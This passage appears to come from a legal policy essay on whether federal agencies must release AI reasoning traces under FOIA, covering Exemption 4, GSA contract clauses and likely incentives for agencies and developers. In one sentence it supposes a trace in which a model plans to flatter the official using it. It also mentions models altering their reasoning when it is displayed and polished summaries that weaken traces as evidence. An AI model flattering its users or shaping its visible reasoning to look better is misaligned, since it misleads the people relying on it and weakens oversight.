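According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. In an earlier post about visible reasoning, Anthropic worried that malicious users could study traces to find ways around the model's safeguards. It also asked, "much more speculatively", what models might do if they learned in training that their thoughts would be on display.

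Government customers don't seem to get better access to reasoning traces. Anthropic states that no display setting returns the raw trace, and it makes no exception for governments. The AWS page describes a version of Amazon's cloud with strict rules about where data goes, built for European customers, including governments, and they get summaries too. A large buyer might be able to negotiate for full traces. McCanna reported that these required an enterprise agreement, but it's unclear whether Anthropic still offers one.

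If the housing agency used Claude with the default settings, its log could contain an encrypted copy of the entire heating trace that only Anthropic can read. The tenants' group might persuade a court that the file is an agency record under FOIA and still receive only pages of unreadable characters. FOIA doesn't clearly require an agency to ask a company to decrypt something the agency has never been able to read.

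### Exemption 4 as a second shield

If a court rejected the deliberative process privilege for a raw trace, the agency or the developer could turn to Exemption 4. It covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies.

The leading case is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture for the annual food stamp sales of every store nationwide. For decades, lower courts had allowed agencies to withhold such figures mainly when release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test 6–3. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide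 whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part, would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

The 2016 amendment on foreseeable harm partly addresses Breyer's concern. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit held that an agency using Exemption 4 must show that release would foreseeably harm the commercial or financial interests of the company that supplied the information.

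A developer that hides raw traces from all its customers can easily show that it keeps them private, but it would struggle with other parts of the test. In a 2023 case about suppliers of an execution drug, the D.C. Circuit held that information has to be commercial in itself, and that commercial consequences from its release aren't enough. The heating trace is about boilers and tenants, but the developer could reply that it reveals how the product works, though that argument is stronger for 50,000 traces than for one. A rival could train a model on a large collection but would learn little from eleven pages about heating inspections.

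The agency may also have trouble showing that it obtained the trace from the developer, since the model generated it from the agency's own prompt. If the agency ran gpt-oss on its own machines, the argument fails. An agency that relies on both exemptions must describe the same text as intra-agency advice and as a company's confidential property. Courts might accept both descriptions, because a hired consultant can have trade secrets, but each makes the other less convincing.

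Exemption 4 matters even if it rarely succeeds, because an agency has much less freedom to waive it than to waive the deliberative process privilege. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, and a company can sue to stop a release. An assistant secretary who wanted to publish a trace could decline to claim the deliberative process privilege, but she couldn't ignore the developer's objection.

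### What federal buyers require

Purchasing rules could give agencies more of the trace than developers offer by default, but so far they mostly concern the model as a whole. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), President Trump signed an order in July 2025 against buying AI models with ideological biases, and in December the White House budget office issued guidance requiring transparency and documentation from AI contractors. Under the order, the budget office was to avoid demanding model weights or other "sensitive technical data" where practicable. Developers would probably put raw traces in that category.

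The General Services Administration's proposed clause applies more directly to individual answers. The March draft required the summary of a system's intermediate steps to cover at least its actions and decision points, its reasons for sending a question to one model rather than another, and its sources, with links and relevant excerpts. The sources might help the tenants' group more than the summarized reasoning would, because they would show which complaints the model used.

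GSA revised the clause in June. As Letson and colleagues note, the new version still requires contractors to let agencies export their data in open, machine-readable formats, and an encrypted trace that only the developer can read hardly meets that requirement. But the draft's exception for trade secrets could let a developer argue that the government owns a trace it isn't entitled to see. GSA would avoid a lot of litigation by stating in the clause whether the government is entitled to see the traces it owns.

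The June draft also doesn't cover models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. If the housing agency's analyst had drafted her memo with her word processor's assistant, the contract might not have required any explanation.

Industry wants the duties narrowed further. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (CGP), a contractors' group, doubts in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that its members could supply intermediate steps. It also asks GSA to drop the audit-log requirement for contractors who merely use AI tools, calling the logging of every use "operationally unworkable". BSA, whose members include OpenAI, argues in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) that the clause should apply only to the companies that develop models, since their customers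 can't impose terms on them. PSC (2026), another contractors' group, considers the duties that the draft passes down to open-weight developers unworkable. That is a fair point if an agency or contractor downloaded the model and has no contract with its developer.

None of this language is binding yet. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that in March GSA put off adding the clause to its main set of government-wide contracts. GSA said it published the June draft to gather comments before deciding on further action. The comment period closed on August 3, and GSA doesn't appear to have issued a final version.

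### If courts generally shield traces

No court has decided whether agencies can withhold reasoning traces, so predictions about a ruling's effects have to rest on the incentives of the people involved. Each depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

If courts treat traces like staff memos and let agencies withhold them unless the agency has adopted them, agencies would have less reason to switch off summaries or delete logs. This assumes that fear of FOIA requests drives those choices, though cost or neglect may matter more. If it does, more traces would remain available to inspectors general and to plaintiffs who can overcome the privilege in court.

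Agencies would also have a reason to leave their real grounds for a decision in the shielded trace. An assistant secretary could ask for a one-line recommendation, read the arguments in the trace, and sign. This assumes that her software displays the trace and that she is thinking about disclosure when she writes the prompt. But courts normally judge an agency by the reasons it states, so an agency that keeps its best arguments secret may lose if the decision is challenged.

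Developers might be more willing to give agencies raw traces if the public couldn't get them, but I doubt this would happen often. Developers also hide traces from private customers, to whom FOIA doesn't apply, so FOIA probably isn't an important reason for hiding them. The deliberative process privilege also belongs to the government, which can choose to publish the traces, so it wouldn't give developers much protection.

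Requesters would probably concentrate on prompts, outputs and source documents, and try to rerun the prompts themselves. Rerunning a prompt works only if the agency releases it and the same model is still available. The June draft would require a contractor to give the agency 30 days' notice before discontinuing a model, but the tenants' group might not hear about it until the model was gone.

### If courts generally release traces

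A ruling for release would make more text public at first. It could then reduce how much text agencies have.

An agency that wanted to avoid disclosure could easily use a hosted model instead of running an open-weight one, leave the default settings in place so that it receives no reasoning summaries, or keep logs for less time. The default matters most because nobody has to decide to hide anything. An agency that never turned summaries on can truthfully tell a requester that it has no readable trace.

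This prediction assumes officials care more about avoiding exposure than about having the traces, and some won't. Staff need traces to find out why a tool keeps rejecting valid invoices, and an agency that expects a lawsuit may want evidence that someone considered the alternatives. The Federal Records Act also limits deletion, although it can't preserve text the agency never received. If GSA's final clause requires summaries, agencies would find it harder to go without them.

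Developers would have to consider how their models look in public. A newspaper might print a government trace in which a model plans to flatter the official using it. If such stories reduced a developer's sales, the developer would have a reason to make its traces read better. For a hosted model, the easiest fix would be to adjust the separate model that summarizes the traces. The developer could still use the unchanged raw trace to monitor the system, but the public would get a more polished account that was less useful as evidence.

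The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, since users see the raw text. It would have to train the model to produce traces that read well, which can make them less informative. This would mainly affect the models whose raw traces agencies can keep. But the developer would have a new reason to train traces this way only if government disclosures embarrassed it more than the traces its other users can already see and publish, which seems unlikely. The developer also can't alter copies of the model that agencies have already downloaded.

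If agencies held large numbers of raw traces from a hosted model, a general rule of release would also let a company request all of them to train a competing model, a use that has little to do with government accountability. Developers would cite this risk when they refused to supply raw traces to agencies, and their Exemption 4 argument would be most convincing in this situation. The risk depends on whether government traces would be worth the wait and the fees, and a rival that can get similar material free from open-weight models may not bother.

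### If courts sort traces by content

A court could instead order the agency to release the facts and any options the model produced unprompted, but let it withhold passages that reveal what an official thinks. This would give agencies a better reason to keep good records. The agency has the burden of proof, so it would need the prompt to show where a passage came from, and might have to release the passage if it had deleted the prompt. This assumes courts would hold missing evidence against the agency, as the burden of proof suggests they should.

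The same rule would give staff a reason to manipulate traces. If a trace is easier to withhold when it repeats an official's views, staff could fill their prompts with opinions, or add one line to the software's settings telling it to restate the user's position at every step. A judge could order the agency to delete the repeated opinion and release the rest of the sentence, but only if somebody reviewed the trace that closely.

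Agencies would also look for ways to avoid reviewing traces by hand, and developers could sell them models that write a second summary for the public, leaving out anything about the user. This assumes that enough agencies would pay for it, which is plausible given how long FOIA offices take to review records. The danger is that agencies would leave to software the decisions that FOIA assigns to them. In the heating file, the developer's half-page summary already omits the three-year option and the remark about the leadership. The public should probably get the option, though the agency could probably withhold the remark. The agency has not claimed an exemption for either omission or listed it in a Vaughn index, so a requester who sees only the summary can't challenge them.

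Requesters would do best to ask only for the prompt and trace behind one decision. They would also have to argue about individual passages, which favors organizations with lawyers. A tenants' group without a lawyer might accept the summary.

### What agencies could get by contract

Under all of these predictions, the government has only modest influence over the products themselves. Federal agencies are probably a small part of a large developer's sales. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed to provide its business version of ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year, so it evidently wasn't relying on them for revenue then. A developer is unlikely to redesign a model for everyone because of a court ruling on FOIA. It is more likely to change the settings on its government service or leave some of that market to competitors. BSA warns that GSA's clause would limit federal access to the newest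 AI products. BSA has an interest in saying so, but the threat is credible if special terms cost more than the contracts are worth.

The government has some bargaining power, because agencies can buy as a group and an official endorsement has value beyond the contract price. It could ask for something less damaging to developers than publishing raw traces. OpenAI and Anthropic already return encrypted reasoning to customers. A contract could require the agency to save those encrypted copies and the developer to decrypt a particular one when an inspector general or a judge asks. The developer's rivals wouldn't see the reasoning, and the agency couldn't prevent later review by leaving summaries turned off.

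This would work only if the developer kept the means to decrypt old traces after it retired the model, so the contract would have to say how long to keep them, perhaps for the six years in which people can generally sue a federal agency. The contract would also have to cover agencies whose software doesn't currently save the encrypted text. The tenants' group still couldn't read the heating trace without a court order, but a judge deciding whether the agency had to release it could read all eleven pages.
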